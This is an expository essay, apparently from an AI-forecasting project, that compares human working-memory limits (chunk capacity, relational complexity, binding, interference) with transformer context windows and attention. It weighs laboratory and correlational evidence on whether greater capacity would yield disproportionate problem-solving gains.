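# Would Relaxing Human Working Memory Limits Make AI Systems Much More Capable?

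## What working memory is, and what an AI model has in its place

Working memory is the system that keeps a small amount of information available while a person thinks with it. Adults can hold only about four separate items in mind at a time and consider only about four interacting variables together. Computers face no obvious limit of this kind, so forecasters ask whether an AI system without it would solve problems far better than people do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2014 passage reprinted as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, suggested that larger working memories might let digital minds immediately grasp relationships that people work out by slow calculation. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), thought that even moderate increases in how much an AI system models at once could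 bring drastic gains.

### Working memory in people

Multiplying 35 by 67 without paper shows most of what "working memory" means. The school method starts with 35 × 7. Five times 7 is 35, so the solver keeps the 5 and carries the 3. Three times 7 is 21, and adding the carried 3 makes 24, so the first partial product is 245. The solver has to remember 245 while working out 35 × 60, which involves carrying another 3 and gives 2,100. The solver then adds the two products to get 2,345.

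Each stage here is easy, but the solver must keep information available between stages. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* likewise describes mental arithmetic as a series of simple stages whose partial results a person must store briefly. The experiment in *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic* used problems ranging from 35 × 4 to 35 × 67, on the hypothesis that extra steps load working memory and disrupt the calculation. Carrying requires a person to store a digit in working memory at one step and retrieve it at a later one, and Imbo, Vandierendonck and Vergauwe list faulty carrying among the most frequent causes of error in mental arithmetic.

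Working memory capacity is the amount a person can keep available in this way. *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues, 2016) uses "capacity" to describe the fact that people can hold only a limited amount, without assuming a reason for the limit. Experimenters usually measure capacity by giving people new material and testing how much they can remember a few seconds later. Accuracy falls as the amount of material grows.

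What counts as one item depends on what a person already knows. The digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2 are seven items to most people. The string 911 007 101 123 has twelve digits, but *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives it as an example of four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person can treat as one because of long-term knowledge, such as knowing that 911 is an emergency number and 007 is a fictional spy. Estimates of capacity have accordingly fallen from George Miller's seven chunks to Nelson Cowan's four, as *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* recounts. Chunking also lets people remember more without any increase in capacity. In work that *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes, people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair, so they recalled about twice as many words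 when the words came in pairs.

A solver has to keep track of which item is which, as well as hold the right items. In 35 × 67, for example, the digits 3 and 5 appear as the number to multiply and again as the product of five and seven, and a 3 has to be carried twice. Keeping track of which item fills which slot, or which feature belongs to which object, is called binding. Oberauer, in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (2019), had people remember word lists of varying length and then tested them on a word picked at random. Errors rose with the length of the list. In nearly all of them, people gave another word from the same list rather than one that had not been on it, so they still remembered the words but not where each one belonged.

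Interference causes errors when stored items resemble or compete with one another. Oberauer and colleagues distinguish three forms, each with a printing analogy. Items can be confused, as when lines of text are so close together that the eye jumps to the wrong one. They can be superimposed, like several words printed on the same spot so that each is harder to read. Or one item can take over features that another needs, as when a typesetter with too few letters cuts them out of an old text to set a new one. The evidence they review favours the first two. If interference is what limits capacity, the limit depends on how similar the items are as well as how many there are, and "four items" is an average across materials rather than a fixed capacity.

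### What a language model has instead

A language model receives text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The user's question, any documents supplied and whatever the model has already written all count toward this limit.

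Most current language models use a design called the transformer, and its central operation is attention, by which the network combines information from other positions in the text. For each position *i* the network computes three lists of numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query at position *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

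wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and the sum runs over all the positions compared. The output is the weighted average Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. If the text contains "245" and "2,100" and the next step is to add them, a well-trained network gives those positions large weights and most others almost none. Attention thus looks things up by content across everything earlier in the window. Each weight comes from comparing two positions, which affects how many things attention can relate in one step.

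Oberauer's *Working Memory and Attention* (2019) distinguishes two of the senses "attention" has in psychology: a limited resource and the selection of information for processing. The transformer's attention operation is closer to selection, but it also somewhat resembles a limited resource, because giving more weight to one position leaves less for the others.

A transformer is a stack of layers, with dozens or more in large models. Each layer applies attention, then does a further calculation at every position, and passes its output to the next layer. The numbers that pass through the layers are called activations. Because the number of layers is fixed, the network can take only a fixed number of successive steps before it must produce a token. Chain of thought gets around this limit by having the model write out intermediate reasoning, which attention can then reach. Once the model has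 written "35 × 7 = 245", later steps can look up the result, much as a person looks at a jotted note.

### Page, mind and memory chip

An AI model's context window of a million tokens and a human's span of four chunks are measures of different things, so we can't conclude from them that the model has a working memory hundreds of thousands of times larger.

| | What it holds | How much | How contents are lost | What using them takes |
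|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human working memory | What a person is thinking with now | About four chunks | Interference, perhaps also decay | Nothing more; they are already available |
| Context window | Text the model has received or written | Up to millions of tokens | No fading; text outside the window is simply absent | Attention must put enough weight on the right positions |
| Activations | The numbers in the current calculation | A fixed quantity per layer and position | Each layer transforms what it receives | Nothing more; they are the calculation |
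| Computer RAM | Any data at all | Billions of bytes | Overwriting or loss of power | A program must fetch them and do something with them |

The context window resembles a page that one can reread, except that attention retrieves the network's processed version of each earlier token. In the usual design, the network computes that version before the later text arrives and never revises it. Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026), point out that a transformer's record of earlier words does not decay with time and that similar words in it interfere with one another far less than they do in human readers. They contrast it with the recurrent network, which compresses everything it has read into a store of fixed size and so is more likely to lose earlier words, as people do.

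Activations are the better counterpart to what a person has in mind at this moment, and a longer context does not enlarge them. Two experiments on older models show that a model can fail to use text that is fully available to it. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models without letting them write out any reasoning. All six could repeat 50 random digits almost perfectly, but the smaller ones began to fail at reversing lists of more than 15 to 20. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on a series of letters. For each letter, the model had to say whether it matched the one that came one, two or three steps earlier. Its performance dropped steeply by the three-step version, about where people's does, although the earlier letters were still in the conversation. Far stronger models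 have since replaced all of these, so the results set no limit on current systems.

RAM differs from both human working memory and a model's context window. Introductory accounts, including *Introduction to Working Memory*, often compare working memory to RAM, which helps beginners understand that its contents are temporary. But the comparison fails to explain what adding more would do. Bostrom himself called a direct comparison misleading. Sotala explains that installing more RAM in a computer simulating a human brain would not give it more working memory, because the limit probably lies in how the brain's networks sort relevant from irrelevant information. Similarly, extra memory chips make room for a longer context window or more copies of a language model running in parallel, but they do not change the trained network.

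### Three ways to relax the limit

"Relaxing the limit" can therefore mean several changes, and a system could have one of them without the others.

*Holding more* means keeping more chunks available. It would let someone multiplying 3,567 × 482 in their head remember every partial product until the final addition. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a longer context window, though text in the window is less readily available to the model than what a person holds in mind is to that person.

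*Relating more at once* concerns a single step of reasoning. Relational complexity is the number of independently varying things a person must consider together in that step. Arity is the number of slots a relation has, so "larger than" has an arity of two and "lies between" has an arity of three. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure only in older patients, only at high doses and only when they take it without food. Someone who looks at age, dose and food one at a time, or even in pairs, may miss the pattern even if they can remember many patient records. A machine counterpart would be a network that could combine more variables in one layer, which a longer context window does not make possible.

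*Running more lines of thought at once* concerns separate trains of reasoning. Many psychologists think that central attention, which deliberate mental operations need, serves only one process at a time. On the accounts Oberauer and colleagues review, even refreshing the contents of working memory can't happen while another process is using central attention. A solver without this bottleneck could compute 35 × 7 and 35 × 60 simultaneously, but it would still need both results before adding them, so it would mainly save time. AI developers can already come close to this by running several copies of a model on parts of a problem, though the copies then have to pass their results to one another.

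### Proportional gains and thresholds

Showing that more capacity helps would not settle the forecasters' question, since they expect it to help a great deal. A useful standard is the proportional gain: an improvement in problem-solving about as large, in relative terms, as the increase in capacity that produced it. If capacity rises from C to C′ and performance from P to P′, the ratio

E = ln(P′/P) ÷ ln(C′/C)

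expresses the relation in one number. It is what economists call an elasticity, and a proportional gain has an E of about 1. Imagine that a person's span doubles from four chunks to eight. If the number of hard problems they solve in a day goes from ten to twenty, E is 1. If it goes from ten to eleven, E is roughly 0.14, and if it goes to eighty, E is 3. Sotala's drastic gains from moderate increases would need an E well above 1.

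The result depends on the measure of performance. If a test score rises from 60 to 90 per cent, the number of correct answers grows by half, but the number of errors falls by three quarters. A score that starts at 60 per cent also cannot double, because the maximum is 100. Measuring the size of the largest problem a solver can manage, or the time it takes to solve a fixed problem, avoids that ceiling.

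Using a single value of E also means assuming that performance improves steadily as capacity grows. Some problems may instead have a threshold of capacity below which the solver cannot do them at all. A small increase in capacity then helps a great deal if it crosses the threshold and not at all otherwise. A person who always loses the 245 while working out the 2,100 will never finish the multiplication in their head, however long they try, but could finish it by writing the 245 down. A threshold is a firm barrier only if the problem is hard to divide into smaller steps or the solver has nowhere to store intermediate results, and a model that writes out its reasoning can usually store them there.

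Steady improvement can also look like a threshold. A solver who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a chain of 100 independent steps about 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent per step this rises to about 90 per cent. Someone who saw only the final answers might conclude that a new ability had appeared, when errors had just become rarer. To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure performance on single steps as well as whole problems, at several levels of capacity.

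### What each kind of evidence could show

Laboratory experiments on people can locate the limit and show that performance fails when a task exceeds it, but they cannot test capacities above the human range, where the forecasts apply. Comparisons between people, or between species, can show whether problem-solving varies with capacity. But people with larger spans also differ in other ways, so a correlation alone does not show how much added capacity would improve problem-solving. Training is closer to a direct test. If practice enlarges a person's span and their reasoning on unpractised tasks stays the same, that counts against a large effect, unless the practice only taught them better ways to chunk the training material.

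Whether lifting the limit on working memory would have drawbacks depends on why the limit exists. A brain that simply lacks storage would benefit from more, but one that keeps little in mind to avoid interference, or to learn general rules, might lose something. For transformers, researchers can prove mathematically that a given network cannot relate certain things in one step, however it is trained. Such a proof may have little bearing on what the same network can do with many steps and a place to write.

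Researchers can change how much text a language model can access while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, an experiment nobody can perform on a person. Such experiments provide the most direct evidence on the effect of holding more information, provided that researchers check whether the model uses the additional text. Ordinary comparisons between models provide weaker evidence, because models with different context windows usually differ in size and training too. This problem is larger for deployed systems, because developers lengthened context windows, expanded training and introduced written reasoning within the same few years, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from the finished product's capability.

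## Laboratory experiments on how much people can hold and relate at once

### From seven items to four

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people can repeat back about seven items after one hearing, and that this number depends surprisingly little on how much information each item carries. His article, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reports that listeners could repeat about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable words. A binary digit carries one bit of information and a word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about ten, so the nine digits carried only nine bits and the five words about 50. Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of chunks, such as digits or words, rather than the number of bits.

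Seven was still too high an estimate of how much people can hold at once, because listeners also repeat a list to themselves and group neighbouring items, as people do with telephone numbers. In 1975 Donald Broadbent found that people recall items from long-term knowledge in bursts of about three, and suggested that Miller's seven came from two systems that each hold three or four. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) cites this result and a study of visual scanning in which people most often processed four items at once, with a range from three to five.

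Nelson Cowan's 2001 review, *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, brought together experiments that prevent rehearsal and grouping. In some, participants repeat a word such as "the" while they study a list, which keeps them from rehearsing it silently. In others, the experimenter reads out digits quickly, stops without warning and asks for the last few, so listeners can't easily group them in advance. In a third type, participants see coloured squares for a fraction of a second, too briefly for anyone to name them all. Adults remembered an average of three to five chunks.

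In one version of the coloured-squares task, participants see N squares, then a blank screen, then a single test square, and say whether its colour has changed. To estimate K, the number of squares a person holds, Cowan assumed that people answer correctly if they hold the tested square and guess if they don't. The chance of holding it is K/N. If g is the chance that a guesser answers "changed", the rate of correct detections H and the rate of false alarms F are

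H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g and F = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting the second from the first gives K = N(H − F). Someone who sees eight squares, detects 70 per cent of the changes and wrongly reports a change on 20 per cent of the trials without one has a K of 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4.

The formula assumes that a person either holds a square or knows nothing about it, and psychologists disagree about that. On one view, working memory has a few fixed slots. Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck (2008) had people pick a remembered colour from a colour wheel. Beyond about three squares, more of the answers were random guesses but the rest were no less precise, as one would expect if there were no slots for the extra squares. On the other view, people divide a shared resource among all the items, so each item gets less as the number grows. Paul Bays and Masud Husain (2008) found that memory for position and orientation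 was already less precise with two items than with one, well below the supposed limit. Later evidence has been mixed. When Kirsten Adam, Edward Vogel and Edward Awh (2017) asked people to report all six items in a display, the last few answers looked like guesses, which is hard to explain if every item gets a share of the resource.

If working memory is made up of slots, doubling them would let a person hold about eight items as sharply as they now hold four. If it is a shared resource, the extra could instead go into remembering the same four items more exactly, which might do little for a problem that involves eight things.

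### Counting variables instead of items

Halford, Wilson and Phillips thought the difficulty of reasoning should be measured by how many variables a person has to relate in a single step, not by how many items they have to store. To add 79 and 86, a person has to store the partial result from the units column, but they also have to work out what 9 and 6 make, and the two numbers jointly determine that answer. Halford and colleagues called the number of variables related in such a step its relational complexity. Each slot of a relation counts as one variable because different things can fill it.

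| Arity | Example | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | Fido is a dog | Which animal |
| Binary | A whale is bigger than a dolphin | The larger thing and the smaller thing |
| Ternary | 3 + 2 = 5 | Two numbers and their sum |
| Quaternary | 4/12 = 32/96 | The four terms of a proportion |

The outcome counts as a variable too, so the relation is binary if how much money people have determines which restaurant they choose. It is ternary if the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when they have plenty of money. It becomes quaternary if hunger also makes people spend more, but only when they aren't poor.

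A task is as complex as its most complex step, assuming that people use the least demanding method available to them. Counting peas in a box takes many steps but is never complex. By contrast, Halford and colleagues give a nine-word sentence that most readers find almost impossible: "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." The reader has to decide who saw, who met and who slept, and whom the man saw and the girl met. There are 18 ways to assign the three people to these roles before the rules of word order narrow them down. Since no verb has an obvious subject until the whole sentence makes sense, the reader has to settle the roles together. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.)

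Halford and colleagues inferred from the evidence on chunks that people can process about four variables in parallel, or one quaternary relation. They reasoned that a variable resembles a chunk, since both are independent units that can carry any amount of information. This is an argument by analogy, and holding four words in mind is different from seeing how four quantities depend on one another. They also drew on a small survey in which 30 academics and graduate students named the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. An interaction is a pattern in which the effect of one factor depends on others. Ten people answered two-way, 14 three-way and six four-way. A three-way interaction involves three factors and an outcome, so the most common answer also corresponds to four variables, though people may misjudge what they can do.

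### How people handle bigger problems

People obviously understand things that involve more than four variables. Halford and colleagues explained this by two methods, segmentation and conceptual chunking.

Segmentation means splitting a problem into steps that are each simple enough to handle, and doing them one after another. Examples are the school method of multiplication and putting coloured blocks in order from a series of clues. A child who hears that A goes before B can place those two blocks. When the next clue is that B goes before C, the child only has to add C to the end, because the blocks on the table already show the order of A and B.

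Conceptual chunking means collapsing several variables into one. Speed is distance divided by time, a ternary relation, but a driver can read it from a dial as a single value, 60 kilometres an hour. This value is much easier to think with, but it no longer shows how speed depends on distance and time. To work out what happens if the distance doubles and the time halves, the driver has to go back to all three variables. A student who treats speed as a single variable can define acceleration as the change in speed over time, then treat acceleration as a single variable and define force as mass times acceleration. Halford and colleagues describe this as a way to build higher and higher concepts without handling more than four variables at once. If they are right, the limit on how much people can relate at once restricts the size of each step in their reasoning more than what they can eventually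 understand.

Neither method works on everything. Halford and colleagues propose testing whether a relation needs all its variables by breaking it into smaller relations, rejoining them and checking whether anything has changed. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts relate a person, a game and a place, but two lists of pairs contain all the information. One records who played what (John played both games, Mark played soccer), and the other records where each game took place (tennis at the school, soccer at the park). Joining the lists gives back exactly the original three facts.

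With a fourth fact, that Mark also played soccer at the school, the list of places has to show soccer at both the park and the school. Joining the lists then produces the false statement that John played soccer at the school. Splitting the facts by person or by place instead of by game also produces false statements. The relation is now truly ternary, because the pairs alone are not enough to work out who played which game where.

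A person who can neither split nor collapse a problem may solve a simpler version instead. They usually get most cases right but miss those where the answer depends on all the variables together. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Graeme Halford warned that workers under time pressure might do this and so make wrong decisions.

### Interactions in bar graphs

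In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues tested the limit with problems that are hard to split into parts. Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up results on an everyday topic, with an incomplete description that the participant had to complete. Every factor in the graphs had two values. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to interpreting this kind of data. The researchers timed their answers, and participants rated their confidence after each problem.

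One of the topics was cakes. The table below gives invented scores out of ten for how much people like eight kinds of cake.

| | Fresh | Frozen | Advantage of fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced chocolate | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Iced carrot | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Plain chocolate | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Plain carrot | 6 | 4 | 2 |

People prefer fresh cake to frozen. Among iced cakes, this preference is stronger for carrot than for chocolate, but among plain cakes it is stronger for chocolate. This pattern disappears when only two of the three factors are considered at a time. Averaged over icing, fresh cake scores 7 and frozen cake scores 3 for both flavours. Averaged over flavour, the scores are again 7 and 3 for both iced and plain cakes. Averaged over freshness, every combination of flavour and icing scores 5. A person who carefully examined all three pairs of factors would conclude that people prefer fresh cake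 by four points and that flavour and icing don't matter.

With k factors of two values each, there are 2ᵏ combinations and therefore 2ᵏ bars: four for a two-way interaction, eight for a three-way, 16 for a four-way and 32 for a five-way. To measure the interaction, give each factor a code s of +1 for one of its values and −1 for the other, and add up the heights y of all the bars with the appropriate signs:

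I = Σ s₁s₂…sₖ y

For the cakes, I is 8. Every bar has the same weight in the sum, so a solver can't leave any of them out.

More bars would make a problem harder even if relational complexity had no effect, so Halford, Baker and colleagues compared problems with the same number of bars. A three-way interaction and a pair of two-way interactions each have eight, and a four-way interaction and a pair of three-way interactions each have 16. They also kept the amount of text similar. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Confidence also fell. After the harder problems, participants made remarks such as "I kept losing information" (*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?*, 2005) and "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland).

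These remarks suggest that participants had trouble holding information as well as relating it. Interactions are hard to split by factor, but a patient solver can still calculate them in small steps. For the cakes, four subtractions give the advantages of fresh cake, which are 2, 6, 6 and 2. Two more show that the advantage changes by 4 from chocolate to carrot for iced cakes and by −4 for plain ones. A last subtraction gives 8. An interaction among k factors takes 2ᵏ − 1 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. The difficulty is remembering which 2 and which 6 belonged to which cakes, a problem of binding that pencil and paper would remove. Matching the number of bars equalised what participants saw, but not how many intermediate results they had to keep in mind. So the experiment is good evidence that experts working in their heads fail at around four factors, and weaker evidence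 that they can't relate more than four things in a single step.

The number four also depends on whether the outcome counts as a variable. In the 1998 paper it did, so a three-way interaction had four variables and a four-way interaction would have five. In 2005 a four-way interaction counted as four. The descriptions may account for the difference, because they encouraged participants to treat the gap between two bars as one thing, such as a preference for fresh cakes, which merges the outcome with one of the factors. With the outcome counted separately, performance began to fall at five variables and reached chance at six.

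Halford went further in the University of Queensland's announcement, saying that people could not understand a five-dimensional world. Mathematicians, however, routinely prove theorems about spaces with five or more dimensions. They may not be able to picture these spaces, but they can work through the algebra a few symbols at a time.

### Arity, strategy, interference or time?

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 1998 paper with commentaries from other researchers, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips replied in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*. Much of the exchange was about whether arity is what limits people.

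James Waltz, Barbara Knowlton and Keith Holyoak supported the theory with a study of patients with brain damage. Participants had to arrange cards by height, using statements such as "Bob is taller than Fred". In the easy version the statements came in order (Bob is taller than Fred, Fred is taller than Sam), so they could add one name at a time. In the hard version the statements were scrambled, and participants had to combine two of them to place a name. Both versions had the same numbers of statements and names. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, scored above 80 per cent on the easy version, even with five names, but only at chance on the hard one. Healthy participants and patients with temporal lobe damage scored above 80 per cent on both. The prefrontal patients also did better than the temporal patients on several memory tests, so general impairment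 can't explain the result. This suggests that brain damage can impair the ability to relate things while leaving much of the ability to hold them intact. The study doesn't show the upper limit in healthy people, because the hard version only required relating two statements.

Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle doubted that people relate so many things at once, since a series of simple comparisons is often enough. Seven-year-olds can put eight objects in order of size, and if that meant relating all eight at once, children would far exceed the supposed adult limit. Halford and colleagues answered that a task's complexity depends only on its most complex step. Someone who knows that A comes before B and C needs only to learn that B comes before C to order all three, so each decision involves at most three items, however long the series is.

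This reply makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave 220 students problems of this kind, with no time limit and no notes. Problems with three letters counted as ternary and those with four as quaternary. Average scores were 9.66 and 9.52 out of ten, respectively, a reliable but tiny difference. On Halford and colleagues' own analysis, however, the students could have solved the four-letter problems in ternary steps. If they did, their high scores are not evidence that quaternary relations are easy.

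Juan Pascual-Leone objected that segmentation and chunking had become loopholes, because whenever people solve a problem that should be too complex for them, a defender of the theory can say that they must have split or chunked it. He also counted differently, arguing that a proportion such as 4/8 = 12/24 involves six units because a person has to consider the two ratios as well as the four numbers. Halford and colleagues replied that the count depends on what the person does. Someone who first works out that 4/8 is 0.5 and then that 12/24 is 0.5 performs two ternary steps. They pointed to their splitting test as an objective check, and *Planning Following Stroke*, a later study using the same method, likewise requires estimates of complexity to rest on sound knowledge of how people do the task. But the splitting test applies to the relation itself, so the theory also needs independent evidence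 of each person's method. Usha Goswami similarly objected that in the studies of children, failure counted as proof that a child could not handle a ternary relation, and no separate test showed when a child was using one.

What people already know also matters a great deal. Dedre Gentner and Mary Jo Rattermann hid a sticker under one of three objects arranged by size, and children had to find another under the matching object in their own set. The sizes were staggered, so the correct object was the one in the same relative position, not the one that looked most similar. Three-year-olds were right 43 per cent of the time and five-year-olds 82 per cent. When the experimenters called the objects Daddy, Mommy and Baby, words the children already knew, three-year-olds reached 84 per cent in a single session, about the same as five-year-olds without the labels. Halford and colleagues replied that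 knowledge and capacity interact, so it makes no sense to ask which is more important. Even so, the result shows that a gap in knowledge can easily look like a limit on capacity.

A puzzle from the educational psychologist John Sweller shows where the limit might matter most. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this maddening, although it amounts to the easy equation x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, with Sunday as day 1 and x as tomorrow. The answer is day 4, Wednesday. Sweller thinks the equation is easier because people have practised equations but not calculations with days. Halford and colleagues agreed that the steps are easy in both cases, but argued that the puzzle is hard to plan, because a person has to see how its parts fit together before finding a way to split it up. If they are right, a mind that could relate more at once would gain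 little on problems with a known method and more on those where it has to devise one.

David Navon questioned whether the experiments showed a shortage of any mental resource. He argued that two mental operations can disrupt each other even when there is plenty of capacity for both, and that counting variables ignores how easily people confuse them. Halford and colleagues thought this applied mainly to studies in which people do two tasks at once. Some of their own experiments had varied the complexity of a single task while tightly controlling the information presented and the answers required. That addresses competition between tasks, but people could still confuse the parts of a single task. The participants who lost track of a four-way interaction were handling many similar differences between similar bars, and Oberauer and colleagues would expect interference under those conditions.

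Cowan raised the possibility that working memory is limited by time rather than space. People might hold few items because they can't refresh more before some fade, just as a restaurant might seat only 50 people because its kitchen can't cook for more without long delays, rather than because the room is small. Cowan's own data on children suggested instead that the load on memory sets the speed of recall. Four-year-olds paused longer between words than eight-year-olds when repeating lists of similar length, but the pauses were nearly the same when each group repeated the longest lists it could manage, about three words for the younger children and four for the older. Halford and colleagues expected both explanations to remain viable. If time is the limit, speeding up every mental operation would let a mind hold more without a larger store.

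### Raven's matrices and the management of goals

The limits on holding and relating information both affect performance on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last one missing. The test-taker works out the rules that govern the shapes and chooses the missing shape from eight options. One rule might be that each row contains a circle, a square and a triangle, and another that the number of lines increases from left to right. Harder problems combine several rules, and some rules are more abstract than others.

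For *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990), Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell recorded students' eye movements and had them talk through their reasoning while solving these problems. Nearly everyone worked in small steps, comparing neighbouring shapes and finding one rule before looking for the next. The best students differed mainly in that they could find more abstract rules and keep track of more goals, such as which rules they had found and which features they had yet to explain.

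Carpenter, Just and Shell then wrote two computer programs to test this explanation. FAIRAVEN, which had no way to manage its goals and lacked the most abstract kind of rule, solved 23 of 34 problems, about as many as the median student. BETTERAVEN added both and solved 32, about as many as the best students. In another experiment, students' errors on the matrices had a correlation of 0.77 with their errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs while remembering a growing list of subgoals. Because the two tests look so different, this correlation supports the idea that both depend on managing goals.

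*Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience*, a later discussion of mental effort, points out that people must often keep in mind knowledge that they will need later but that doesn't interact with what they are considering now. Relational complexity doesn't include this knowledge, yet it seems to account for much of the difficulty of Raven's matrices.

The two programs come closer than any experiment on people to showing what happens when a reasoner can manage more. Correct answers rose by about 39 per cent from FAIRAVEN to BETTERAVEN, and errors fell from 11 to two. But the comparison does not show how much performance improves for a given proportional increase in capacity, because BETTERAVEN also had a new kind of rule and its capacity for goals was not measured as a multiple of FAIRAVEN's. BETTERAVEN's goal management made it look for rules one at a time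 and record what it found, so its improvement did not come from considering more rules at once.

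## Comparisons between people and between species

If working memory limits reasoning, people and species with more of it should reason better. Researchers can check both predictions without changing anyone's capacity.

### How closely working memory and reasoning go together

A correlation measures how consistently people who score higher on one test also score higher on another, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Its square is the share of variance the two tests have in common, so tests with a correlation of 0.5 share a quarter of their variance.

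Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara (2024), in *Which “working memory” are we talking about?*, tested 1,272 people aged 18 to 39 from five American universities and the Cleveland area. In one memory test, symmetry span, participants memorised the positions of a series of red squares and judged whether a pattern was symmetrical before each one. Scores on this test correlated at 0.40 with scores on Raven's matrices, so the two sets of scores shared 16 per cent of their variance.

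Lucky guesses and lapses of concentration pull that figure down. Psychologists estimate how much they matter from a test's reliability, which is roughly how well it agrees with an equivalent version of itself. It was 0.74 for symmetry span and 0.76 for the matrices. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

0.40 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.76) ≈ 0.53

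That raises the shared variance to 28 per cent. Researchers can go further by giving several tests of each ability and estimating what the tests of one ability have in common. This estimate, called a latent variable, leaves out luck and whatever is peculiar to one test, such as a knack for remembering grids. Burgoyne and colleagues used four tests of working memory capacity and four of fluid intelligence, and found a correlation of 0.76 between the two latent variables, or 58 per cent of the variance. The figures of 16, 28 and 58 per cent all correctly describe the same people. The last best reflects how the underlying abilities are related, but it depends on the choice of tests. With only the three tests that mix memorising with another task, the correlation was 0.66.

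Much of a well-known dispute in 2005 was about such choices. In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal had found latent correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between working memory capacity and reasoning ability, and concluded that reasoning ability is little more than working memory capacity. Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle then pooled 86 samples and found an average correlation of only 0.48, after correcting for unreliability. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway objected that this average included too many kinds of test. In 14 data sets with latent variables specifically for fluid intelligence, they found an average of 0.72, though single data sets ranged from 0.41 to 1.00. Klaus Oberauer and three colleagues reanalysed Ackerman's data and got 0.85. *Working Memory and Intelligence: Different Constructs*, the reply to these critics, maintained that the two are distinct.

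| Estimate | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman, Beier and Boyle | 0.48 | 23% |
| Kane, Hambrick and Conway | 0.72 | 52% |
| Oberauer and three colleagues | 0.85 | 72% |
| Burgoyne and colleagues | 0.76 | 58% |

For reasoning, the higher figures are more relevant, but some of them are probably inflated. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* that Kyllonen and Christal used arithmetic problems to measure both working memory and reasoning, so people who were good at arithmetic would have done well on both tests. Chuderski (2022) describes in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* a study in which a correlation of 0.94 fell to 0.74 once the researchers adjusted for motivation, anxiety, openness to experience and age. In another study, working memory shared all its variance with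 an intelligence test given under a strict time limit, but only 36 per cent when people had almost unlimited time. Hurried test-takers seldom reach the hardest problems, so a short time limit may make a reasoning test more like a memory test.

Even a perfect correlation between memory span and problem solving would not show that the two increase in proportion. Suppose everyone with a span of four chunks solved 20 problems and everyone with a span of five solved 21. The correlation would be perfect, but 25 per cent more capacity would go with 5 per cent more solutions, an E of about 0.22.

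### Storage, attention or binding?

Đokić, Koso-Drljević and Bilalić (2024), in *Past reflections, present insights*, found that most earlier tests did not support the idea that capacity matters most on the problems that require people to hold the most. They then gave 543 people three memory tests and a set of Raven's matrices. Capacity was no more closely related to success on the harder matrices, or on those with more rules, than to success on the rest. One might expect a closer relation on those matrices if the obvious explanation of the correlation is right and people who can store more have more to reason with.

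This result is weaker evidence against the storage explanation than it looks. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2020) simulated reasoners whose performance depended on capacity, and found that the correlation could rise, fall or stay level as problems became more demanding. For instance, a problem that nearly everyone fails hardly separates people with large capacities from people with small ones, even if solving it takes a lot of capacity.

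Randall Engle and others have long argued that the tests mainly measure control of attention, which includes keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and letting go of information that is no longer useful. The results of Burgoyne and colleagues fit this view fairly well. They also gave people updating tasks, such as deciding whether each letter in a stream matches the one three places back. These tasks require people to hold few items but keep discarding old ones. Performance on them had a correlation of 0.84 with fluid intelligence, compared with 0.76 for the capacity tests. The researchers suggest that problem-solving depends heavily on dropping hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. They add that people who are better at forming and dissolving bindings would show the same pattern.

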